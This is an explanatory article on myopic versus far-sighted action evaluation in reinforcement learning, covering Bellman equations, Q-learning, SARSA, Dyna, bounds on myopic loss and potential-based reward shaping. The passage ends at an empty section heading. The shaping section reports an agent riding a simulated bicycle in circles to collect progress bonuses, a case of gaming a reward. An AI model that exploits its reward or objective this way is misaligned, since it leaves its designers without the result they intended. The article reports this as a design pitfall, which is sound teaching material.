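# Planning versus myopic action evaluation in reinforcement learning

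## What is the difference between an action's immediate reward and its long-run value?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward and finds itself in a new situation, where it acts again. An action usually changes what the agent can do afterwards, so researchers can score it either by its immediate reward or by its long-run value, which is all the reward that follows from it. A myopic agent chooses actions only by their immediate reward.

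A taxi driver gets two requests at once on a busy evening. One rider will pay well for a trip to a distant suburb, and the other will pay less for a short trip to the theatre district. The suburban trip has the higher immediate reward, which is the fare, but it ends on a street where nobody is looking for a taxi, so the driver has to come back empty. The short trip ends beside a crowd leaving a show, so it may well have the higher long-run value, measured by the driver's earnings over the whole night.

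Ride-hailing companies face this choice thousands of times a minute. A common method is to collect requests for a few seconds, give every possible pairing of driver and rider a fixed weight, and solve for the best set of pairings. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022), a paper on dispatching, calls these "disjoint and myopic assignment problems", because the method matches each batch without considering later ones. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lyft replaced its matching algorithm with one that chooses matches using estimates of drivers' future earnings. Lyft tested the two algorithms against each other for weeks in most of its markets and estimated that the new one added more than $30 million a year in revenue. That figure covers the whole redesign, including real-time learning, so it does not isolate the gain from considering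 future earnings.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical description of such problems is the Markov decision process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five parts: a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ.

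In Lyft's version, the state is a driver's location, the time, and the nearby supply of drivers and demand for rides. The action is to serve a particular request or stay idle for a while. The reward is the driver's earnings from the trip, or zero for idling. The transition takes the driver to the rider's destination, and Lyft's engineers treat that as certain.

A state is "Markov" if, once it and the current action are known, the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of the next state and reward. Whether this condition holds depends mostly on how the designer defines the state. If a taxi's fuel level limits which trips are possible, a state that leaves out the fuel level breaks the condition. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, point out that a designer can always restore it by using the entire history as the state, though such a state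 may be too large to be practical.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. For example, a driver's policy might be to always take the nearest request, or to refuse all trips out of town after ten o'clock.

### Return and the discount factor

The quantity that the agent should make large is the return, the sum of the rewards from now on. In most formulations later rewards count for less:

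return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. In a task that never ends, a γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite. For example, if no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1−γ).

That same quantity, 1/(1−γ), serves as a rough horizon of 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away carries about 35% of its full weight, and one thirty steps away carries about 4%. Gazi and colleagues also interpret γ as the probability that the process continues after each step instead of stopping for good. The expected number of steps is then 1/(1−γ), and the discounted return equals the expected undiscounted sum of rewards up to the random stop.

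Each step is one decision, though, and its duration can vary. One taxi trip may last five minutes and another fifty. If a designer divides the same evening into more, shorter steps without changing γ, the horizon becomes shorter in clock time.

When γ = 0, every term of the return after the first vanishes, leaving only the next reward. A discount factor can appear in both the objective people use to judge the agent and the score the agent uses to pick its actions, and the two values can differ. A myopic agent has γ = 0 in its own score. This is a fault only if the objective counts later rewards.

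### Three scores for the same action

The simplest score for an action is its expected immediate reward, r(s, a), which is the average reward the agent receives right after taking action a in state s. Computing it doesn't require predicting where the action leads or assuming what the agent will do next.

An action's long-run value depends on what the agent is assumed to do afterward. The suburban trip, for example, is worth more to a driver who will wait at the suburb's railway station for the next train than to one who will drive straight back. The score Q^π(s, a) makes this assumption explicit by naming a policy π. It is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s now and follows π from then on. The action a need not be the one π would pick, so the score can be used to evaluate a single departure from the policy.

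Q*(s, a) is instead the expected return of taking action a in state s and then following the best policy. When a problem has finitely many states and actions, and γ is below 1, at least one policy is best in every state. No other policy has a higher expected return from any state, so Q* is never lower than Q^π for any π. In the field's terms, estimating the return of a fixed policy is "prediction" and finding the best policy is "control" (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*).

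Both long-run scores obey an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who worked on these problems in the 1950s. For a fixed policy it reads:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ Q^π(s′, a′) ]

The letter E stands for an average, which runs over the next states s′ that the action may lead to and over the actions a′ that π may choose there. In words: the long-run value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted long-run value of whatever the agent does next. For best play the equation is:

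Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

The average is now only over next states, because the agent takes the highest-valued action in each one. The equations replace an infinite sum of rewards with a relation between neighbouring states, and each equation has exactly one solution.

A myopic agent leaves out the second term on the right, the discounted value of the position that the action leads to. This term is the difference between immediate reward and long-run value. At γ = 0 it disappears, and r, Q^π and Q* are equal. At larger γ, leaving it out changes the agent's choice only if the discounted values of the resulting positions differ by enough to outweigh the difference in immediate reward. For example, a driver whose better-paid trip also ends in the better place would choose that trip with or without considering the future.

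Value iteration, one way to solve the equation for Q*, further connects the scores. It starts from the guess that all long-run values are zero. Putting that guess into the right-hand side gives r(s, a), the immediate reward. Putting the result back in gives a score that covers two steps of best play, and another round covers three. The myopic score is therefore the first entry in a sequence that converges to Q*. Chen and colleagues show that every round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the horizon 1/(1−γ), regardless of the number of states.

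### When actions do not affect later states

In some problems, expected future reward cannot change the ranking of actions. For example, a trial might assign each new patient to one of several treatments. The patient's characteristics are the state, the treatment is the action, and the patient's outcome is the reward. The next patient's characteristics do not depend on which treatment the last patient received, so expected future reward is the same for every treatment. The treatment with the highest immediate reward therefore also has the highest long-run value.

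This kind of problem is a contextual bandit, where "context" is another word for the state. Gazi and colleagues define it as a Markov decision process with a horizon of one step, in which the action does not affect the next state. They contrast it with systems that make many decisions about the same person. HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that suggests going for a walk, is one such system. In such a programme, a suggestion might prompt a walk today but also irritate the user and make them more likely to delete the app. A score that counts only today's walk misses the second effect.

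Researchers use "bandit" and "Markov decision process" both for kinds of environment and for the algorithms designed for them, which can be confusing. A team can run a bandit algorithm on a problem where actions have later effects. The algorithm will then behave myopically, choosing actions without accounting for those effects, which still occur.

Even in a true bandit problem, it can be worth trying an unfamiliar treatment with a worse expected outcome now, because the result will improve later choices. This delayed benefit comes from what the agent learns, since the treatment doesn't change the next patient's state. An agent that already knows the expected rewards has no such reason to accept a worse expected outcome.

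### What "one-step" can mean

Writers on reinforcement learning use "one-step" for three different procedures, of which only immediate-reward evaluation is myopic. It scores an action only by r(s, a), the reward for that one step, and ignores all later rewards.

A one-step backup updates a value estimate after a single move. The agent adds the reward it has just observed to γ times its current estimate of the next state's value, then shifts its old estimate towards the sum. "One" refers to the number of observed rewards used in the update. Later rewards still count, because the next state's estimated value includes them. Chen and colleagues use "one-step lookahead" in this sense for the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Q-learning, one of the best-known reinforcement learning algorithms, uses one-step backups to estimate Q*, so it is not myopic.

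One-round policy improvement starts from an existing policy, often the behaviour policy β that produced the data. The designer estimates Q^β once, and the new policy picks the action with the highest Q^β in each state. Policy iteration, a classical algorithm, repeats the evaluation and improvement to approach the best policy, while one-round improvement stops after the first pass. Q^β still measures full long-run value, so the new policy takes distant consequences into account. However, Q^β is calculated as if the existing policy will choose every later action. Suppose the suburban trip is worthwhile only if the driver then waits at the station, but under the existing policy the driver always returns empty. The trip will then have a low Q^β, even though a driver who changed both decisions together would gain.

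A greedy agent takes the action with the highest score, so whether it is short-sighted depends on which score it uses. It is myopic if it maximizes the immediate reward r, but it acts optimally if it maximizes the optimal long-run value Q*.

### Far-sighted behaviour, planning and models

A far-sighted policy gives up reward now for more reward later, however it came to do so. Planning means computing possible futures, comparing them, and choosing on the basis of that comparison. A driver who turns down the suburban trip after picturing the empty road back has planned, while a colleague who turns it down because years of bad evenings have left a dislike of that suburb has not. The colleague resembles an agent that chooses by looking up stored values fixed by past training. An agent can also plan without being far-sighted. A chess program that searches two moves deep does plan, but it may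 still take a pawn that loses it the game on move six. In theoretical work, Chen and colleagues use "planning" to mean computing Q* and the best policy from a fully known environment. That computation can finish before the agent's first move and leave only a table, which the agent can use to act far-sightedly without planning at the moment of choice. In situations that an agent has practised, good stored values and good planning can produce identical behaviour, so a test for planning has to change something that the stored values cannot yet reflect.

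Model-based and model-free algorithms differ in what they estimate from data. A model-based algorithm first estimates the transition probabilities and the reward function, then computes a policy as if those estimates were accurate. This sense of "model", which Rawat distinguishes from the economist's, includes no theory of anyone's preferences or beliefs. The part of the model that predicts which state follows from a state and an action is a world model. If the rewards change, the designer can reuse it to compute a new policy without collecting new experience. A model-free algorithm, such as Q-learning, estimates values or adjusts the policy directly and never builds an explicit model. Both labels describe the training procedure, whereas planning is something an agent does when it chooses. A model-based algorithm can therefore produce a finished table, as in the theorists' use of "planning".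 An algorithm that builds no explicit model may still train a neural network whose internal computations come to predict future states, but only evidence about the particular network can confirm or rule this out.

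## How does Q-learning count consequences that arrive later?

A game with two decisions is small enough to work through by hand. The agent starts in state S, where it can choose "take", which gives 4 points and ends the game, or "invest", which gives no points and leads to state M. In M, "finish" gives 10 points and three other actions give none. All four end the game. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

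The immediate reward is 4 for *take* and 0 for *invest*, so a myopic agent chooses *take*. The long-run value of *take* is also 4, because nothing follows it. The long-run value of *invest* depends on what the agent does in M. A policy that picks uniformly at random finishes a quarter of the time and earns 2.5 points in M on average, so its value for *invest* is 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25. The best policy always finishes, so Q*(S, *invest*) = 0.9 × 10 = 9.

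Under the random policy, take has a higher value than invest, even though the values count every later reward. Raising γ to 1 would not change that, since invest would still be worth only 2.5. The value of invest depends on how often the agent finishes. If it finishes with probability p, invest is worth 9p at γ = 0.9, which exceeds 4 when p is above 4/9, or about 44%. Under the best policy the agent always finishes, so invest is worth 10γ and beats take whenever γ is above 0.4.

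After one round of policy improvement on data from the random policy, the new policy chooses "finish" in M but still chooses "take" in S, so it never reaches M. A second round, which evaluates this new policy, raises the value of "invest" to 9 and corrects the choice in S. One round would have been enough if the behaviour policy had chosen "finish" more than 4/9 of the time.

### The update, term by term

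An agent that uses Q-learning can arrive at the value 9 without knowing the rules of the game and without good data. Christopher Watkins introduced the method in a 1989 thesis. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action in each state. After it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes that one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

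The target is r plus the discounted maximum, and it serves as a new estimate of the action's value. The error is the target minus the old entry. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects, so at α = 0.5 the entry moves halfway to the target. When an action ends the episode, there is no next action, so the target is just r.

The target looks like the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for Q*, with two substitutions. The agent uses the one next state it reached instead of averaging over every possible next state, and it uses its current table instead of the true Q*. Over many visits, small corrections average out the luck in individual transitions. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) describes most reinforcement learning algorithms as step-by-step versions of value iteration.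 Each update handles a single state and action, whereas value iteration sweeps through all of them.

Bootstrapping means updating one estimate using another. It lets an agent learn from a single move instead of waiting for the episode to end and using the return it actually received. However, the target's accuracy depends on the entries for the next state. While all of M's entries are 0, the target for invest equals its immediate reward, 0.

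The maximum is the highest entry for the next state, whichever action the agent then takes there. Suppose Q(M, finish) has reached 7.5, and the agent invests and then tries one of the worthless actions. The target for invest is still 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75. The poor choice in M does not count against investing, because the agent could have made a better one. To find the maximum, the agent only looks up values it has already stored, as Georgiev and colleagues point out, so it does not need to simulate M.

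Taking the maximum of uncertain estimates tends to give too high a value, because the highest estimate is often high by chance. If the rewards for all four actions in M varied randomly around an average of 0, the highest of the four entries would usually be above 0, and invest would look better than it is. A variant called double Q-learning reduces this bias by using one table to choose the best next action and another to value it.

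### How the reward reaches the earlier choice

Suppose every entry starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent plays invest and then finish in every episode. The two entries change as follows.

| After episode | Q(S, invest) | Q(M, finish) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 7.31 | 9.69 |

In the first episode, the agent updates the entry for invest before it has found anything of value in M, so the entry stays at 0. It then finishes, receives 10, and moves the entry for finish halfway to 10, which is 5. In the second episode, the target for invest is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the entry rises to 2.25. In the third, the target is 6.75 and the entry rises to 4.5, exceeding the true value of take for the first time.

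After n episodes, the entry for finish is 10/2ⁿ short of its final value, and the entry for invest is 9(n + 1)/2ⁿ short of 9. Both errors shrink toward zero, but the error for invest shrinks more slowly because its target depends on an entry that is still rising. The delay grows in longer tasks. If the only reward comes at the end of a chain of ten decisions, it takes ten episodes to affect the entry for the first decision.

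A higher learning rate shortens the lag without removing it. At α = 1, the entry for finish jumps to 10 in the first episode, and the entry for invest jumps to 9 in the second. Georgiev and colleagues prove that in tasks without randomness, a learning rate of 1 makes the whole table exact after finitely many updates, as long as the agent keeps visiting every state and action. In a task with random rewards, a rate of 1 would make each entry depend only on the latest outcome.

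### When the table converges to Q*

In the trace, the agent was forced to invest. An agent that always picks the action with the highest entry might never invest. If it tries *take* first, that entry rises to 2 while the entry for *invest* stays at 0, so it keeps taking, and the entry for *take* climbs towards 4. Although its update rule counts later rewards, this agent behaves exactly like a myopic one because it never experiences the rewards that follow investing.

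Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges to Q* with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The theorem also requires bounded rewards, a separate table entry for each state and action, and suitable learning rates. The rates for each entry must add up to infinity, so that the corrections can overcome any starting error. Their squares must add up to a finite number, so that random fluctuations die out. A rate of 1/2 on the first visit, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on satisfies both conditions. A constant rate of 0.5 fails the second condition and works in the take/invest game only because nothing there is random.

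Watkins and Dayan note that Q-learning may not converge correctly unless values are stored in a table, with a separate entry for each. This matters in practice because most modern systems store values in a neural network, where changing one value also shifts others.

The conditions do not require the agent to play well while it learns, or its experiences to form a continuous sequence, so it can learn from shuffled records of somebody else's play. Unlike one round of policy improvement, repeated Q-learning updates bring the entry for invest to 9 even when the records come from the random policy, whose own values favour take.

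The proof turns the agent's history into a card game. Each experience becomes a card listing its state, action, reward, next state and learning rate. The newest card is on top of the pile, and the bottom card holds the table's starting values. To play an action in some state, a player searches down the pile for a card with that state and action, then flips a coin whose probability of heads is the card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards beneath it. On tails, the player discards the card and searches further down. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting value for that state and action and stops.

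Watkins and Dayan show that the Q-learning table always holds the exact optimal values for this card game. As the pile grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real environment, so the table approaches Q*. The pile also explains the lag in the trace. After one episode, the invest card lies beneath the finish card, so a player who invests arrives in M with no finish card left and collects only the starting value of 0. After two episodes, a newer invest card lies above the first finish card. The player now collects the 10 points if both coins land heads, which has a probability of 0.25, so the table holds 0.25 × 0.9 × 10 = 2.25.

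Real agents can't make infinitely many tries, so they have to decide how much to explore. A common rule, called ε-greedy, picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest entry in the table. Georgiev and colleagues varied ε on small navigation grids, with 100 runs per setting. On one representative grid, agents with ε at 0.5 or below never learned the whole table correctly within the limits of the run. Agents with ε at 0.75 did so in 76% of runs, and those at 0.9 did so in all of them. However, the agent with no random exploration was the fastest to learn the value of the starting state.

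The starting values explain why that agent succeeded where a greedy agent in the take/invest game can fail. In the grid tasks, every estimated cost starts at the same low value. An action's estimated cost rises after the agent tries it, so untried actions have lower estimates and the agent explores without any randomness. High starting values would have the same effect in the take/invest game. If every entry started at 20, trying take would lower its entry to 12, and the greedy agent would invest next.

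### SARSA and the value of the policy in use

SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, takes its name from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. It differs in one term of the update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning would use the highest entry. If the agent invests and then tries a worthless action in M, SARSA's target for invest is 0, while Q-learning's is still 6.75. Averaged over many visits, SARSA's entries estimate Q^π for the policy π the agent is following, including its random exploration.

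An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 that has learned to prefer finish will choose it 92.5% of the time, since some of its random moves also land on finish. SARSA's value for invest is then about 8.3, which is still higher than its value for take. With ε = 0.8, the agent chooses finish only 40% of the time, and SARSA's value for invest falls to 3.6, below its value for take. Q-learning's value for invest approaches 9 in both cases. Both methods count later rewards and differ only in which later actions they assume the agent will take.

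Singh et al. call Q-learning "off-policy" because it can update values using hypothetical actions that the agent did not take. SARSA is "on-policy", which means the values it learns depend on how the agent explores, so a convergence proof has to specify more about that exploration. SARSA's values also converge to Q* if the agent keeps trying every action but makes random moves less and less often.

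Q* can be a poor guide for an agent that keeps making random moves. In a standard teaching example, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 points for a fall. Q-learning finds the shortest route, along the edge, which is optimal for an agent that never slips. But when a tenth of its moves are random, the agent sometimes falls, and it scores lower during training than a SARSA agent, which learns a longer route away from the edge.

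### Using the finished table

After training, an agent in S looks up the values of its actions, finds 4 for take and 9 for invest, and picks invest. The comparison doesn't involve M, finishing or the 10 points, and the table doesn't record that invest leads to M. Storing a value for each action lets the agent choose without a world model. If it had stored only a value for each state, it would know that M is worth 10 but would need a world model to know which action leads there.

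The policy is far-sighted without looking ahead when choosing, because training has already included the later reward in the stored values at S. Relying on stored values also makes the agent slow to adjust, a weakness that revaluation tests exploit. If finish stopped giving a reward, the agent would keep investing until new experience had updated the values at S.

### Dyna: replaying a learned model

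Plain Q-learning uses each experience once, then discards it. Georgiev and colleagues measured how inefficient this is by comparing Q-learning with an agent that first explored the whole grid and then ran Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, on the resulting map. On the same representative grid, the mapping agent was about 135 times faster than the fastest version of Q-learning and took about 23 times fewer actions.

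Watkins and Dayan observed that an agent with a memory of its past episodes can learn more from them by reusing them after adjusting the learning rates. In the limit of endless reuse, it finds the best actions for the sample of the environment it has seen, which may differ from the environment itself.

In 1990 Richard Sutton proposed a family of agents called Dyna that learn a world model and practise on it. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes a version built on Q-learning, Dyna-Q. In its simplest form, the agent repeats three steps:

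1. It acts, observes the reward and next state, and makes the usual Q-learning update.
2. It records that reward and next state in a second table, which serves as its world model.
3. It draws a state and action at random from those it has tried before, looks up the predicted result, and applies the same Q-learning update as if the event had just happened. It does this a fixed number of times before acting again.

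After one real episode of invest and finish, the entry for finish is 5 and the entry for invest is 0. Replaying invest once raises its entry to 2.25 without another real episode. With enough replays of that first episode, the entry for finish approaches 10 and the entry for invest approaches 9.

*Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, tests Dyna-Q in a maze with 47 open squares, where the only reward is 1 point for reaching the goal. Without replays, the agent needed about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance, even though the experimenters had tuned the settings to suit it. It needed about five episodes with 5 replays per real step, and about three with 50. Halfway through the second episode, the agent without replays had learned only the last move before the goal. The agent with 50 replays already had good moves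 for much of the maze, because its replays had spread the goal's value back to earlier squares while it was still near the start.

Rawat attributes the figures of 25 and three to Sutton's original experiment, but Sutton used 0, 10 or 100 replays and a different learning rule, which stores the policy separately from the values. Sutton's results showed the same pattern, and with 100 replays the agent generally found and followed the shortest path by its fourth trip.

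Dyna needs less real experience but more computation, since an agent with 50 replays makes 51 updates for every step it takes. Early in training, most of those updates change nothing, because they update one square with a value of 0 from another. Prioritized sweeping, a refinement of Dyna, wastes fewer updates by starting from entries that have just changed and working backwards.

Replays also depend on the model being right. Sutton let agents learn a short path through a maze, then blocked it and opened a longer one elsewhere. The Dyna-Q agents reliably found the new path after about 800 steps. In another maze, Sutton opened a shortcut but left the old route usable. The basic Dyna-Q agent never switched to the shortcut because its model still had a wall there, and each replay reinforced the old route. The only agent to find the shortcut had a bonus for actions it had not tried recently.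 Before the maze changed, this agent earned slightly less reward because the bonus kept it checking for changes that had not happened.

Sutton calls these replays planning, and they do use a model to compute possible futures. But a Dyna-Q agent chooses by looking up stored values, as a plain Q-learning agent does. The difference is that replays can change those values between choices. Suppose the agent starts a game in M and discovers that *finish* no longer gives a reward. Replays can then lower the value of *invest* before the agent invests again. Someone who watched only its choices in S would see it switch to *take* without trying *invest* again, and could easily conclude that it had looked ahead.

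## When does a myopic agent choose the wrong action?

A myopic agent picks action a over action b whenever a has the higher immediate reward. Whether that is a mistake depends on where the two actions lead. Let V*(s′) be the value of a state under best play, which equals the highest Q* of any action available there. Let Δr be a's extra immediate reward, and ΔV be b's advantage in expected next-state value:

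Δr = r(s, a) − r(s, b)

ΔV = E[V*(s′) after b] − E[V*(s′) after a]

Subtracting the Bellman equation for a from the one for b gives

Q*(s, b) − Q*(s, a) = γΔV − Δr

The agent prefers a when Δr is positive, but b is the better action when γΔV exceeds Δr. The agent therefore errs when

0 < Δr < γΔV

In the take/invest game, Δr is 4 and γΔV is 9, so the error loses 5 points if the agent plays perfectly after the choice. An agent that corrects this one choice but stays myopic afterwards may gain less, or nothing, because it may waste the better position.

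### How much the agent can lose

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R. The myopic agent's first reward is at least as high as the best policy's from the same state, so the best policy can only be ahead in later rewards. After discounting, the best policy's later rewards total at most γR + γ²R + γ³R + … = γR/(1−γ), and the myopic agent's total at least 0. The myopic agent's return therefore falls short of the best policy's by at most γR/(1−γ), which is 9R at γ = 0.9 and 99R at γ = 0.99.

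A simple problem comes very close to this limit. One action gives a reward of 0.01R and leads to a state where all later rewards are zero. The other gives no immediate reward but leads to a state that gives R at every step. At γ = 0.9, the myopic agent takes the first action and gets a discounted return of 0.01R, while the best policy gets 9R.

### Delayed payoffs, traps and scarce resources

Most myopic errors are small, but they can add up. Suppose a machine earns 5 points a day, and servicing it means earning nothing that day but 6 points every day after. At γ = 0.9, servicing it today is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54, while never servicing it is worth 50. The myopic agent never services it because it compares only the current day's earnings, which are 5 points without the service and 0 with it. Delaying the service by one day loses only 0.4 points, but the agent delays it every day, and the discounted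 losses add up to 4. If γ is below 5/6, never servicing the machine is worth more, so the myopic agent chooses correctly.

A single myopic choice can cause a lasting loss if it leads to a state the agent can't leave. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point per step indefinitely, or take 3 points once and enter a state with no rewards that it can never leave. At γ = 0.9, staying out has a discounted return of 10, so the myopic agent loses 7 points by taking the 3. If the agent could return after one unrewarded step, it could collect 3 points every other step, for a discounted return of about 15.8, and the myopic choice would be the best one.

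A myopic agent can also choose wrongly when an action has a small chance of leading to a trap, a state with no future reward. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 per step, and a risky one gives 1.2 but may lead to a trap. At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always taking the safe action is worth 10, so a trap probability of about 2.2% per step is enough to cancel the risky action's 20% higher reward. A myopic agent takes the risky action at any trap probability, because the trap never affects the immediate reward.

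A myopic agent can also choose wrongly when an action uses up a scarce resource, because it ignores what the resource could have earned later. Suppose a theatre has one ticket left and two days to sell it. Today's buyer offers 50, and there is a 70% chance that someone will offer 100 tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding the ticket is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63, but a myopic seller takes the 50. If the theatre had a ticket for each buyer, selling one today would not reduce tomorrow's expected revenue, so the myopic choice would be right.

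### Paying for information

An agent can benefit from giving up some immediate reward to make an observation because of what it learns, just as it can from trying an unfamiliar treatment. When the agent cannot see the full state, it acts on its belief state, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the hidden facts.

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) tested agents on problems of this kind. In the simplest, the agent guesses a hidden fact that has two equally likely values. A correct guess earns 1 point, a wrong guess loses 1, and using a test that is right 75% of the time loses 0.1. Guessing without a test earns 0 on average, so an agent with γ = 0 guesses at once. Testing once and then guessing earns 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average.

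Cooper and Velasquez use "myopic" for an agent that looks one observation ahead, which is less short-sighted than γ = 0. That agent ran one test and earned 0.40 on average, while an agent that searched four steps ahead ran 3.22 tests and earned 0.49. The myopic agent stopped after one test because a second has no value on its own. A result that agrees with the first leaves the guess unchanged, and one that disagrees returns the odds to even. The second test is worth running only if the agent can keep testing after a disagreement.

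The same effect can stop an agent from gathering any information. In another of their problems, the agent must pick the one correct tile on a 6-by-6 grid, for 10 points if right and −50 if wrong. Each scan deducts 1 point and indicates, with 80% accuracy, which part of the grid holds the target. One scan raises the chance of picking the right tile from 1 in 36 to 1.6 in 36. Because a right pick scores 60 points more than a wrong one, this improvement adds exactly 1 point to the expected score, which the deduction cancels. The agent that looked one scan ahead never scanned, and it found the target 2.7% of the time, about the same as guessing at random. Two different scans together add 2.6 points to the expected score, more than the 2 points deducted, and an agent that looked two steps ahead scanned about 16 times and succeeded in 73.7% of episodes. On an 8-by-8 grid, two scans add only about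 1.5 points, and the two-step agent's success rate fell to 2.5%.

Cooper and Velasquez also varied the discount factor, running 500 episodes per setting. Their main agent receives a bonus for the information it expects from each observation. In the diagnosis problem, it must use tests to identify which of four conditions is present. Each test deducts 1 point, a correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 50. In the selection problem, one of four options is worth 10 points and the rest are worth 1, and each inspection deducts 0.5. Tests and inspections are 80% accurate.

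| Problem | γ | Observations | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.9 | 5.82 | 86.4% | −3.98 |
| Diagnosis | 0.95 | 6.08 | 89.2% | −2.56 |
| Diagnosis | 0.99 | 9.88 | 97.2% | −1.56 |
| Selection | 0.9 | 2.06 | 59.2% | 5.30 |
| Selection | 0.95 | 2.06 | 60.4% | 5.41 |
| Selection | 0.99 | 4.95 | 85.6% | 6.23 |

The rewards in the table are undiscounted totals, and by that measure the agents at γ = 0.9 stopped observing too early. This is partly because observing delays later rewards, and discounting reduces the value of delayed rewards. At γ = 0.9, delaying a 10-point reward by one step lowers its value by 1 point, which equals the penalty for a diagnostic test and is twice the penalty for an inspection. At γ = 0.99, the same delay lowers its value by 0.1 points.

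A low discount factor did not always have this effect. In both problems, an agent without the information bonus made about as many observations with a discount factor of 0.9 as with 0.99, probably because its search, only two or three steps deep, already made it stop observing early. In a third problem, with a single kind of observation, the agent with the bonus was right at least 99% of the time at every discount factor. The bonus can also lead an agent to gather too much information. In the two-value guessing problem, it raised the number of tests to 5.55 and lowered the average reward from 0.49 to 0.39.

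### When myopia is harmless

If actions do not affect later states, as in a contextual bandit, ΔV is 0, so the condition for error can never hold. Myopia is also harmless if, in every state, the action with the highest immediate reward also has the highest Q*. The order of the remaining actions doesn't matter, since the agent never takes them.

Between these cases and the worst one, the possible loss depends on how much the agent's choices affect its future. If the expected next-state values of the available actions differ by at most D in any state, the agent loses at most γD with each myopic choice and at most γD/(1−γ) in total. For example, if D = R/10 and γ = 0.9, the total loss is at most 0.9R, a tenth of the general limit.

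### Putting the future into the reward

A designer can also make myopia harmless by changing the reward. Adding rewards for progress, known as reward shaping, is a common way to speed up learning, but it can backfire. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough earns more than one that reaches the goal.

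Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each transition the bonus

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that moves to a state with higher potential and then returns loses what it gained. More generally, the discounted bonuses along any path are −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁), then −γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. When these are added, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The shaped problem's optimal values are therefore Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the best action doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other form of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

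Potential-based shaping preserves the order of long-run values, but it can change the order of immediate rewards, because γΦ(s′) depends on which state the action leads to. If the potential is set to V*, the expected immediate reward becomes

r(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The shaped reward is zero for the best action and negative for every other. In the take/invest game, for example, it is −5 for *take* and 0 for *invest*. An agent that maximises only its next shaped reward therefore follows the best policy, and someone who saw only its choices could not tell it from an agent that maximises the long-run value of the original reward.

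However, the designer can only know V* by having already solved the problem. An estimate can be good enough. If every state's estimated value is within ε of V*, the agent's total loss is at most 2γε/(1−γ), or 18ε at γ = 0.9. An error that is the same in every state doesn't change the agent's choice, because it shifts every action's score equally.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an ordinary learning algorithm gets little of this benefit if it keeps the original discount factor, because it still estimates distant consequences that the shaped reward already includes. The designer must also lower the discount factor to exploit the shaping. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as a learner with ordinary rewards if the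 potential is added to the second learner's initial Q-values. The potential therefore works like an initial guess about long-run value, which later experience can correct.

### Recommending for the next click or for the whole visit

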